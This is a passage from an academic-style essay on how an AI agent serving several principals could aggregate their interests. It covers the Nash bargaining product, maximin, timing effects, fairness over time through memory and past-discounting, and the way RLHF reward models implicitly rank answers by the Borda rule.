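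A rule that gives priority to the worst moments need not favour the present. *Priority and Time* considers whether to use resources to relieve one person's suffering now or save them to relieve another person's greater pain later. Under such a rule, the agent would save the resources because the later pain is worse.

Different discount factors make remaining futures especially hard to compare. Suppose a day of the robot's service is worth 1 to either person, and Alice's discount factor is 0.5 while Bob's is 0.9. Having the robot for ever would be worth 2 to her and 10 to him. If Alice gets the first four days and Bob gets the rest, she has 1.88 and he has 6.56. Maximin gives Alice about the first fifteen days, which raises her value to almost 2 and lowers his to 2.06. Compared with the four-day split, Bob loses 4.5 and Alice gains about an eighth of a unit. Maximin favours Alice here only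 because she is more impatient. Time-consistent weights instead move influence towards Bob.

Comparing whole lives also causes trouble when the principals belong to different generations. Harsanyi points out that if technology will make later generations richer anyway, maximin requires the present generation to save nothing for them. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that people in his original position care about their descendants. Utilitarianism has the reverse problem of requiring too much saving. Frank Ramsey's 1928 calculations implied that a nation might have to save more than half its income. Harsanyi thought more realistic assumptions about how much later generations would benefit could lower this figure.

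Schmidt (2024), in *Egalitarianism across Generations*, describes four generations, each made up of two equal groups. In one outcome, one group in every generation has 10 and the other has 5. In the other, both groups in a generation have the same amount, which alternates between 5 and 10 from one generation to the next. Both outcomes contain four groups at 10 and four at 5, so every rule from the plain sum to leximin ranks them equally. Most people would probably find the second outcome more equal. An agent that shares this judgement has to give extra weight to inequality between people alive at the same time.

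## What would a Nash product change?

Unlike the sum and maximin, the Nash product, which selects Y for Alice and Bob, doesn't require anybody to compare their utilities.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and have to settle on one. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He plotted every available deal, including lotteries, on a graph of the two people's utilities, and required the agreed deal to meet four conditions:

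1. Pareto optimality: no other deal is better for both people.
2. Symmetry: if the graph looks the same when the two people swap places, they gain equally.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals they would not have agreed on doesn't change the agreement.
4. Scale independence: changing the zero or unit of either person's utilities doesn't change the agreement.

Nash stated the first three conditions as assumptions and built scale independence into his set-up. He proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains.

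To apply his proof to Alice and Bob, we can use scale independence to divide Alice's utilities by 7 and Bob's by 4, so that Y gives each of them 1. No plan or lottery then has a total above 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into Y would raise the product above 1, but Y already has the largest product. So we can imagine a larger set of deals that contains all the real ones, is symmetric between Alice and Bob, and has no total above 2. In that set, symmetry and Pareto optimality together require the deal that gives each of them 1, which is Y. Removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the agreement, so they agree on Y.

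In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, swap possessions without using money. Under the product rule, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill hands over a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which has a higher total (18 against 17) but a lower product (56 against 60).

Payments change this if both people value money in proportion to the amount. They should then make the bargain with the highest total and use a payment to share the gain equally. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities were amounts in euros. The robot would follow X, and Alice would pay Bob €5.50, leaving each of them €6.50 better off. The product and the sum then select the same plan, and the product also determines the payment.

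Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned the product from a prediction about two bargainers into a rule for ranking a whole society's options. They measured gains from an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, and proved that only the product satisfies their criteria of rationality. Such a low origin can change the choice, because placing it 100 units below having no robot has the same effect as adding 100 to both people's utilities, which, as we saw, makes the product select X.

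### Where the weights come from

How much the product changes depends on the percentage change in each person's gain. A 1 per cent rise in one person's gain roughly offsets a 1 per cent fall in the other's. At Y, 1 per cent is 0.07 of Alice's units or 0.04 of Bob's. Doubling one person's gain exactly offsets halving the other's.

Y therefore also maximises a weighted sum, in which we divide Alice's utility by 7 and Bob's by 4:

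U_Alice / 7 + U_Bob / 4

This comes to 1.96 for X, 2 for Y and 1.84 for Z. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.36 for Alice and 0.64 for Bob. When the robot may randomise, the plan with the largest product always maximises a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is 1 divided by their gain. So someone who applies the product once is still adding up utilities. The product differs from the equal-weight sum in where the weights come from. Harsanyi wanted them to reflect how much a unit matters to each person, whereas the product's weights depend on what each person stands to gain in this bargain.

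The weights therefore change with the options. If Alice and Bob later face the mirror-image choice, the plan worth 4 to her and 7 to him has the highest product, and the weights swap. An agent that recalculates the product for every choice has no fixed weights, so it must violate one of Harsanyi's premises. It violates the independence axiom for lotteries, because it can prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome.

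Recalculating the product for each decision can also waste opportunities. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) shows this for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and treats the choice as a bargain between theories. The same problem arises when the bargain is between people. Suppose the robot must either fetch Bob's painkillers, worth 10 to him, or polish Alice's chisels, worth 1 to her. It must also either stop a leak in Alice's workshop, worth 10 to her, or water Bob's lawn, worth 1 to him. If the robot applies the product to each decision separately, it tosses a fair coin both times, and each person's expected utility is 5.5. If it applies the product to both decisions together, it fetches the painkillers and stops the leak, and each person gets 10. A robot maximising the equal-weight sum would fetch the painkillers and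 stop the leak whether it took the decisions separately or together.

A designer could apply the product once to the robot's whole policy and then keep the resulting weights. But the designer would have to foresee the decisions the robot will face, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can do this in practice. They think a usable rule should give roughly the same answer when we consider only a few decisions at a time.

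The product also requires information about how strong people's preferences are, though it doesn't need a common unit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single comparison between two options can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. The product treats these cases very differently because it favours options with broad approval. Asking people to pick the best of three options, or recording how long they take to answer, can supply some of the missing information.

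### What happens if there is no agreement?

The disagreement point can determine which plan has the largest product. In this table, the robot can randomise among the same three plans, and only the disagreement point changes.

| Disagreement point | Alice | Bob | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0 | 0 | Y |
| Bob rents a basic gardening robot | 0 | 2 | Y |
| Bob rents a better gardening robot | 0 | 3.5 | Z |
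| Alice dumps scrap on Bob's garden | 0 | −20 | X |
| A coin toss decides who picks the plan | 8.5 | 2.75 | 36% chance of X, 64% of Y |
| Each person's lowest utility among X, Y and Z | 5 | 1 | 30% chance of X, 70% of Y |

A better outside option helps Bob because it reduces what he gains from an agreement. If he can rent a robot worth 2 to him, his gain from Y falls from 4 to 2 and his weight doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, which isn't enough to change the choice. If the rented robot is worth 3.5, the product is 3.5 for Y and 5 for Z, so Bob gets Z, his favourite plan.

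The last two rows use disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest for moral theories, where there is no fact about what would happen without an agreement. The lowest utilities depend on which plans are listed. If the list also includes the scrap plan from earlier, Bob's lowest utility falls to −20 and the robot follows X. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to count only Pareto-optimal plans, which would exclude the scrap plan.

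Threats work in the same way. If Alice will dump scrap on Bob's garden unless they agree, his gain from X rises from 1 to 21, because keeping his garden clean now counts as a gain. The product is then 252 for X and 168 for Y, so Alice gets her favourite plan without having to carry out the threat. Nash's paper excludes such cases by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) treats two-person cooperation more generally and derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

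Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. One reply is that an agreement has to benefit everyone who could refuse it, so it must take some account of their alternatives. A designer could accept both points by counting what Bob can get by leaving Alice alone, but not what Alice can do to hurt Bob. This would count Bob's rented robot but not Alice's scrap.

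Prior advantages are harder to deal with. If Bob can rent a robot only because he is richer than Alice, the product gives him more because he already has more. Similarly, whichever of Critch's two nations is more likely to win an arms race would have more influence over the shared AI system. The nations may well agree to this, but Nash's conditions take the disagreement point as given, so they can't show that the result is fair.

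### Principals who gain nothing, and principals who are outnumbered

If any principal gains nothing, the Nash product is zero however much the others gain. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training AI assistants, treats this as an advantage. It scores an answer by the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, so an answer that gives either one zero welfare scores zero.

But if one principal can't gain from any plan, every permissible plan scores zero and the rule can't rank them. Nash considered only cases where both people could gain. The designer could leave a principal who can't gain out of the product and require only that the agent not make them worse off. Even when everyone can gain, the agent must first discard every plan that leaves somebody below the disagreement point. Otherwise, a plan that leaves Alice 3 and Bob 4 below that point would score 12, the same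 as X.

Another solution is to add a small constant to every gain. *FairFRESH* (Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini, 2026) does this in a system that recommends food from a shared pantry. The system assigns items one at a time, starting from empty bundles, so without the constant every product would be zero at first. The constant makes the product depend somewhat on units. If we add 1 to Alice's and Bob's gains, Y still wins, but if we divide Alice's utilities by 100 before adding 1, Z wins. The effect was small in *FairFRESH*'s tests, where rescaling one household member's utilities changed at most 1.5 per cent of the assignments.

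The number of people who share each set of tastes also matters. Suppose Alice shares the robot with four people who all have Bob's tastes. The product is then 7 × 4^4 = 1,792 for Y and 5 × 4.5^4 = about 2,050 for Z, so the gardeners get their favourite plan. A plan that gave Alice nothing would still score zero, however many gardeners it pleased. This protection is weaker than it looks, because it disappears as soon as she gains anything at all. In a group of 100, raising 99 people's gains by 10 per cent outweighs cutting the last person's gain to one twelve-thousandth of its original size.

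The designer could instead count the four gardeners as one party by raising each one's gain to the power of 1/4. Y would then win again, by 28 to 22.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use such powers to give each moral theory an influence that matches its probability. Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' powers add up to the original's. With people, somebody has to decide whether four owners are four parties or one, and two nations of very different sizes would probably disagree. Scale independence removes the need for an exchange rate between utilities, but someone still has to decide how much weight each side gets.

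### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Suppose X becomes available only after Alice and Bob have agreed on Y. Under Nash's rule they keep to Y, because independence of irrelevant alternatives makes X irrelevant. But Alice could now get 12, so settling for 7 is a larger concession than before. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes four axioms for two people, with monotonicity replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives. The resulting solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain without leaving the other below the disagreement point.

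For Alice and Bob, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 28 per cent chance of X and a 72 per cent chance of Y. It is worth 8.41 to Alice and 3.15 to Bob, about 70 per cent of the most that each could gain. Under Y alone, Alice gets 58 per cent of her maximum and Bob gets 89 per cent of his. If X were not available, the solution would be a lottery between Y and Z worth 6.44 to Alice and 4.14 to Bob. Alice therefore benefits from having an extreme option on the list, which gives her a reason to add such options. She has the same incentive when the agent scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1.

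Like Nash's product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on the units of utility but needs a disagreement point. It is also as hard to reconcile with a single consistent ranking. Peitler and Schlag prove that no aggregation rule that satisfies their rationality condition always agrees with either solution.

### Reconciling the sum with maximin

There is also a case for the product that doesn't rely on Nash's conditions. Suppose we know where each person's zero should be but can't compare their units. If the robot may randomise and can benefit everyone at once, we can choose units so that the sum and maximin recommend the same plan and everybody gets the same utility from it. That plan is the one with the largest product. For Alice and Bob, we again divide by 7 and 4:

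| Plan | Alice, divided by 7 | Bob, divided by 4 | Sum | Worst-off principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.71 | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.25 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | **2** | **1** |
| Z | 0.71 | 1.13 | 1.84 | 0.71 |

Someone who cares about both the total and the worst-off person then doesn't have to choose between them. Extreme utilities, which can dominate a sum or maximin, also have no special influence on a product. (Lying can still pay. If the robot must choose one of the three plans outright, Bob can get Z by reporting that Y is worth 3 to him instead of 4.)

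The weak point is the choice of units. We divided by 7 and 4 because Y gives Alice 7 and Bob 4, so the agreement between the two rules isn't independent evidence that these gains matter equally. If we learned that one of Bob's units matters as much as ten of Alice's, Z would have a higher total than Y (50 against 47). Maximin would select X, where Alice gets 12 and Bob gets the equivalent of 10, because Alice would be the worse off of the two in both Y and Z, with 7 and 5. The product would still select Y, because rescaling Bob's utility doesn't change how it ranks the options. The case for the product is therefore strongest when we know nothing about how people's utilities compare, and it weakens as we learn more.

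Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that maximising the product doesn't always lead to compromise. If ten hours of the robot's time are worth the same per hour to each person, the product is highest when Alice and Bob get five hours each. But it is just as high when a coin toss decides who gets all ten, since each person expects the same from the toss. People who want to share things out would rarely be just as happy with the toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for moral uncertainty, bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising a weighted sum, though they don't consider the matter clear-cut.

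Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining approach, partly because it avoids comparisons between theories and prevents a theory with extreme stakes from determining the decision alone. In one of their examples, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the donations cancel out. Both theories rank funding bed nets against malaria above this split, so representatives of the two theories would agree on bed nets if they could bargain. The example is a good argument for looking for mutual gains, but a weighted sum can also select the bed nets, so the example doesn't by itself favour the Nash product over the sum.

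### What people choose

Moore and colleagues tested whether the sum or the product better matches people's judgements. They recruited US adults through an online work platform and asked them to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size by different amounts, for instance by reducing the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise".

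In one example, a proposal saves two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume, or both. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants.

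| Responses | With the area chart | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree: chose the product's proposal | 165 of 216 (76%) | 116 of 216 (54%) |
| Rules disagree: chose the sum's proposal | 26 of 216 (12%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| Rules agree: chose the proposal both favour | 97 of 132 (73%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

Random guessing would give 33 per cent in each row. The area chart should have made the sum's proposal more attractive, so the strong preference for the product in that condition is impressive. The results without charts are less reliable, because most responses there chose a different proposal even when the rules favoured the same one. Participants also preferred the product to maximin, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, when the recommendations differed.

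The wording may have influenced the result, since "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. The study also didn't test scale independence, the product's most distinctive property. All three groups received benefits in the same unit, such as dollars or days, so participants could compare them directly. The results are good evidence that people dislike very unequal divisions, but weaker evidence that they would ignore real differences in how much a benefit matters to each group.

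The sum and the Nash product usually recommend the same proposal. When Moore and colleagues randomly generated scenarios with outcomes between 1 and 101, the two rules differed in 17 per cent of them. In a collection of moral dilemmas, they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5 per cent. These rates depend heavily on how one assigns the numbers.

Moore and colleagues also gave the task to language models of the time. GPT-4, the most capable, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in most conditions, when both rules led to the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance.

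In later experiments with different tasks, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 newer models distribute work among 12 smaller language models, counting each task as a benefit to its recipient. Most of the 20 prioritised productivity and accepted severe inequality. Each model's score was a measure of equality multiplied by a measure of efficiency. Only five scored better than random assignment, and none scored as well as a simple rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest. The results may not carry over to dividing benefits among people, because the recipients were language models.

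*Fair Like Us?* (2026) directly compared models' judgements of fairness with people's. The judgements matched best when somebody's share was extremely large or small, which is also when people agree most with one another. Models were more inclined than people to call a division fair when nobody would prefer another person's share.

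## Can an agent that cares about fairness keep to its plans?

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot has one free afternoon. It can tidy the shed they share, and a tidy shed is worth 0.4 to each of them. Or it can toss a coin and spend the afternoon on the winner's own work, which is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each expects 0.5 from the toss, so both prefer it to having the shed tidied. Once the coin has landed, the robot can still tidy the shed instead.

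| | Tidy the shed | Toss, before it lands | Do Alice's work, after she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | **1** | **1** |
| Product | 0.16 | **0.25** | 0 |
| Worst-off principal | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0 |

Before the toss, all three rules choose the coin. If Alice wins, a robot that maximises the sum does her work as planned. A robot that applies the product or maximin again prefers to tidy the shed, and it would prefer the same if Bob had won. The toss then achieves nothing, and each person gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they expected. (If the robot may randomise again after the toss, the product recommends a 5/6 chance of tidying the shed, which also abandons the plan.)

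The robot can even leave both people worse off than if it had tidied the shed at the start. Suppose the toss takes time, so that tidying the shed afterwards is worth only 0.3 to each person. A robot that adds up the square roots of expected utilities scores the toss at 1.41 and the shed at 1.26, so it tosses the coin. After Alice wins, it scores her work at 1 and the shed at 1.10, so it tidies the shed. Both people get 0.3, when tidying the shed at the start would have given them 0.4 each. Gustafsson (2021) objects in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that rules giving priority to people with low expectations can prescribe a series of choices that leaves everyone with worse expectations. Prioritarians who adopt such a rule to respect the Pareto condition therefore still violate it over a sequence of choices.

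### Myerson's timing effect

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied the effect of timing in general. He considered rules that pick one allocation of utilities from any convex and comprehensive set of possible allocations. The set is convex when lotteries are allowed, and comprehensive when it is always possible to give somebody less.

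Suppose a coin toss will determine which of two sets of options a group faces. The group can choose a plan for both cases now, or wait for the toss and then apply its rule to whichever set it gets. Myerson's *linearity* condition requires each person's expected utility to be the same either way. He proved that a Pareto-optimal rule can meet this condition only if it maximises a weighted sum of utilities.

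His second theorem uses a weaker condition, *concavity*, which requires only that nobody expects less from choosing now than from waiting. Combined with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it allows only two kinds of rule, utilitarian and egalitarian. In the shed example, an egalitarian robot gives each person an expected 0.5 if it decides before the toss and 0.4 if it waits. The timing therefore matters, but Alice and Bob agree that the robot should decide early.

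Under the Nash product, they may disagree about this too. Suppose on heads the robot has only one useful job, worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob. On tails it has two hours to divide, each worth 1 to whoever gets it.

| When the robot decides | On heads | On tails | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the coin lands | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Before the coin lands | 3 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

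If the robot plans ahead, it promises Bob both hours on tails to make up for Alice's advantage on heads. Alice would rather it waited for the coin toss, but Bob would rather it decided now. Leximin gives the same results here. The egalitarian rule in Myerson's theorem avoids this dispute only because it gives everyone an equal gain, even when that is wasteful. Under that rule, a robot that waited would give Alice only 1 of the 3 she could get on heads. Few designers would want that, so concavity favours the sum more than the wording of the second theorem suggests.

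Unlike Harsanyi's argument for the sum, Myerson's doesn't assume that the agent's ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms. But it is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects those axioms because they value fair chances. Such a person thinks it matters whether the robot chooses before or after the toss, and linearity implies that it doesn't.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* does so by replacing Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity and keeping his other three conditions. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies all four, and it scales each principal's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. But its weights depend on the options available, so an agent that recalculates them for each decision no longer maximises a fixed weighted sum.

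An agent that maximises a fixed sum of its principals' utilities abandons its plans if the principals discount the future differently, so the theorem doesn't show that such an agent always keeps to them. An agent with some other rule can also keep to its plans if it doesn't apply the rule from scratch after every toss.

### Keeping to the toss

The simplest way to do this is for the robot to commit at the start, applying its rule once to whole plans and then carrying out the best one. In the case with the free afternoon, this robot does Alice's work after she wins, just as it would if it were maximising the equal-weight sum. More generally, if a designer can foresee the decisions the robot will face, they can use a fairness rule once to set the weights of a sum, which the robot then maximises, as we saw with the Nash product. But once Bob has lost, he still has a reason to ask the robot to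 apply the rule again from that point.

Another way is to count Bob's chance of winning as something he has already received. Diamond thought a coin toss fairer than naming a winner, and his critics have asked why the robot should toss only once. If a toss is fairer than giving Alice the afternoon, then after she wins, a second toss seems fairer than letting her keep it, and the robot could go on tossing forever. Epstein and Segal reply that Alice and Bob no longer have equal claims after the first toss, because Bob has had his chance.

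They use an example about health and money to show how to build this into a rule. One unit of health, worth 10, can go to only one of two people. The two can also share two units of money, and each person's first unit is worth 2 and their second is worth 1. Under the product rule, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. After the toss, this plan would leave the winner with 12 and the loser with 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would leave them with 10 and 3, a product of 30, so an agent that applies the product rule again at this point breaks the plan.

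Epstein and Segal's updated rule is equivalent to adding, before multiplying, what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way:

- Keep the plan: (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196
- Give the loser all the money: (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180

The agent now keeps the plan. In the shed example, the same method gives (1 + 0) × (0 + 1) = 1 for Alice's work and (0.4 + 0) × (0.4 + 1) = 0.56 for the shed, so the robot does Alice's work. As with the weights that shift under different discount factors, the agent gains time consistency by giving up time invariance. Its ranking of the same two futures depends on what could have happened earlier but didn't, so it has to keep a record of those possibilities.

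Bob could object that he can't enjoy a chance he has lost. It is also unclear how far back to count past chances. Harsanyi, whom Epstein and Segal quote, asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If past chances count, perhaps Bob's chance of being born with Alice's advantages counts too, and the robot needn't toss a coin. Epstein and Segal leave open the starting date and the weights at that date. For a household robot, the day of purchase is a natural starting date, but a government has no obvious one.

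A third approach is to judge only outcomes, by applying the product or maximin to each possible result and then taking the average. The toss scores 0 whoever wins, so the robot tidies the shed, even though both people wanted the toss. It has no reason to change its mind later.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give an example with less extreme stakes. Under one plan, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9. Under the other, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person expects 45 from the first plan and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. An agent that judges outcomes by adding the square roots of the two amounts overrules them, because the total is 12 under the first plan and 13 under the second, however the coin lands.

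Mongin and Pivato report that the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico accept this drawback. They want policymakers to focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Policymakers who follow this approach typically spend more on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people very badly. The approach again suits a government better than a household robot. A robot that committed at the start, or counted past chances, would give Alice and Bob the toss they both asked for.

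### Why fairness needs a memory

If the robot has another free afternoon next week, it doesn't need a coin, because it can do Alice's work this week and Bob's the next. That gives each of them a total of 1, compared with 0.8 from tidying the shed twice. A robot that plans both weeks together and applies maximin to the totals will keep to this plan. In the second week, Bob's work brings both totals to 1, while tidying the shed would leave Alice with 1.4 and Bob with 0.4.

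But the robot has to remember whose work it did first. Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about 24 doughnuts shared among three children, A, B and C. Children eat doughnuts quickly, so nothing in the room shows who has had the most, and whether the next choice is fair depends on who got the earlier doughnuts. A real case is COVAX, the international programme that distributed Covid vaccines, which aimed for countries to progress at the same rate and took past deliveries into account when allocating doses.

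Alamdari and colleagues describe a standard of fairness over time, which they call a fairness scheme, with three components:

- A *status function* measures how well each person has done so far, for instance by counting their doughnuts.
- A *filter* selects the times at which to assess fairness.
- An *aggregation function* combines everyone's status at those times into one score.

The choice of filter can greatly affect how fair an allocation appears. Suppose A gets the first eight doughnuts, B the next eight and C the last eight. A *long-term* assessment counts only the final totals, which are equal at eight each. With a *periodic* assessment after every twelve doughnuts, the first comes when A has eight, B four and C none, so the product of their shares is 0. If the children had taken turns, each would have four and the product would be 64. An *anytime* assessment applies after every doughnut.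 Perfect equality is then impossible, since someone has to get the first one, but turn-taking comes much closer to it. A designer can also tie the assessment to events, such as the delivery of each million doses of a vaccine.

If the aggregation function first turns each date into a single fairness score and then adds up the scores, the total doesn't show who did badly. If Alice is ahead of Bob one month and he is equally far ahead of her the next, the total can be the same as if she were ahead in both months. Most people would say that the advantages cancel out in the first case but not in the second. To reflect this judgement, the function has to add up each person's advantages and disadvantages over time before combining the results across people.

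To test how an agent can learn to be fair, Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. At each step, each of five customers has an 80 per cent chance of being at the counter, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. When a customer does get the doughnut, the agent's reward is the sum of log(n + 1) over all five customers, where n is the number of doughnuts a customer has received so far. The agent gets no reward for a wasted doughnut. At the last step, the reward would be about 15.2 if every customer had 20 doughnuts, but only 4.6 if one customer had all 100.

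Their method, FairQCM, stores the counts and also learns from imagined experience. After each real step, it works out up to 32 variations in which every customer had already received one or two more doughnuts. In ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM achieved higher fairness scores than the other learning methods, including one that stored the same counts but learned only from real steps. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which had to learn what to remember, beat some of those with explicit counts. The results show that imagined experience speeds up learning, but they don't measure how unfair an agent would be without memory, because every learning agent tested had some form of it.

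### Serving different principals at different times

Taking turns can also help when principals disagree about values. Klassen and colleagues use the term *temporal pluralism* for an AI system reflecting different people's values at different times because no single decision could satisfy them all. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has eaten at their preferred type of restaurant, and it multiplies together the counts from every round.

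Suppose each of the five friends likes a different type. If everyone has had two favourites after ten dinners and four after twenty, the score is 2^5 × 4^5 = 32,768. If one friend has had three after ten dinners, another only one, and the rest two, the score is 24,576, even if everyone has had four by the end. If a friend gets none in the first ten dinners, the score is zero, and the assistant can't make up for that with later dinners.

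Picking a friend at random each time would also give everyone a fair share on average, but a given friend would have about an 11 per cent chance of never being picked in ten dinners. Deliberate turn-taking avoids this. Klassen and colleagues add that choosing a fair fraction of the time may not be enough, because some occasions matter more than others. For example, a friend might willingly give up several ordinary dinners to choose the restaurant on their birthday.

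Temporal pluralism works best when decisions are frequent and have similar stakes. If Alice wants to cut down an old tree and Bob wants to keep it, the robot can't follow her wishes this year and his the next. It could compensate Bob, but then it has to compare the value of the tree with that of the compensation, which brings back the problem of weighing one person's utility against another's.

### Letting past benefits fade

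A complete record of past benefits can make learning harder. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can hold everything a fairness assessment needs only if people's status takes a limited number of values, and a running total has no upper limit. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to discount the past as well as the future. At each step, the agent updates its record Z_i of what principal i has received:

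new Z_i = gamma_p × old Z_i + u_i

Here u_i is the latest benefit and gamma_p is a number from 0 to 1. If gamma_p is 1, the agent keeps a complete record, and if it is 0, the agent considers only the present. For values in between, the record cannot exceed the largest possible benefit in one step divided by (1 − gamma_p). If that benefit is 1 and gamma_p is 0.9, the limit is 10, whereas a complete record could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. A benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps when gamma_p is 0.9, and in about 69 steps when it is 0.99.

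Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten recipients and two resources to hand out at each step. A resource was usually worth between 0 and 1 to a recipient, but always at least 0.8 to two advantaged recipients. The agents learned for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. Fairness, measured by maximin or the Nash product, had 90 per cent of the weight in their reward.

- Agents without a memory learned to favour the two advantaged recipients, which led to high inequality.
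- Agents with a complete record were fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than those without a memory.
- Agents that discounted the past kept inequality low even in the longest episodes. A gamma_p of 0.99 worked well for both measures of fairness, while 0.9 was enough for the product.

Kumar and Yeoh measured the final inequality in undiscounted totals, so discounting the past led to fairer results even when the whole past was counted. But a million steps amount to only 100 of the longest episodes, and some of the weaker agents still seemed to be improving when training stopped. Maximin also depends only on the differences between people's totals, so an agent could subtract the lowest total from everybody's, as one of the agents in the doughnut shop did. Its numbers would then stay small as long as it treated people fairly, but Kumar and Yeoh did not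 try this. Their results are good evidence that ever-growing totals make learning difficult, but weaker evidence that an agent has to discount the past.

Forgetting also makes it harder for the agent to keep its promises. Suppose the robot gives Alice 5 units more than Bob and plans to make it up to him 20 steps later. If gamma_p is 0.9, her lead will count as only 0.6 units by then, and the robot will stop repaying Bob long before he has caught up. Historical discounting, which lets old weights fade, has a similar effect on bargains between patient and impatient principals.

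Kumar and Yeoh think some forgetting is desirable in itself, partly because people tend to forgive old wrongs over time. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. If the robot hands out one unit per step and applies maximin to a complete record, Bob gets everything for the next ten steps. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was absent. With gamma_p at 0.9, Bob gets only the next five steps before Alice has another turn, but at 0.99 he still gets ten.

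However, the robot would treat Bob the same way if he had been there from the start and it had ignored him for ten steps, when he would have a much stronger claim to the full ten. Discounting the past can't separate the two cases, because the discount depends on how long ago Alice received her benefits, not on whether Bob had a claim to them at the time. A designer who wants to compensate Bob only for the steps in which the robot ignored him should record when each principal joined and compare their totals from that date.

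## Which rule do present AI systems follow?

Most developers of language models never choose an aggregation rule, but their training methods apply one anyway. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A standard reward model treats all the choices as noisy reports of a single set of preferences. If the people want different things, the scores become a compromise between them.

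### Three groups and three answers

Suppose 100 people in three groups compare answers A, B and C, and their utilities are already on a common scale.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to each of 55 people | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Utility to each of 25 people | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Utility to each of 20 people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total utility | **305** | 205 | 190 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 32.5% | **62.5%** | 55% |
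| Majority votes won | 0 | 1 | **2** |

The standard reward model assumes that the chance of someone picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if the first answer leads by 1, and 95 per cent if it leads by 3. Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always brings a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, which is the Borda rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that this result holds exactly if the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score.

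In the example, if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.63 for C. B comes first, although A has by far the highest total utility. The model also predicts that 55 per cent of people prefer B to C, when in fact 55 per cent prefer C to B.

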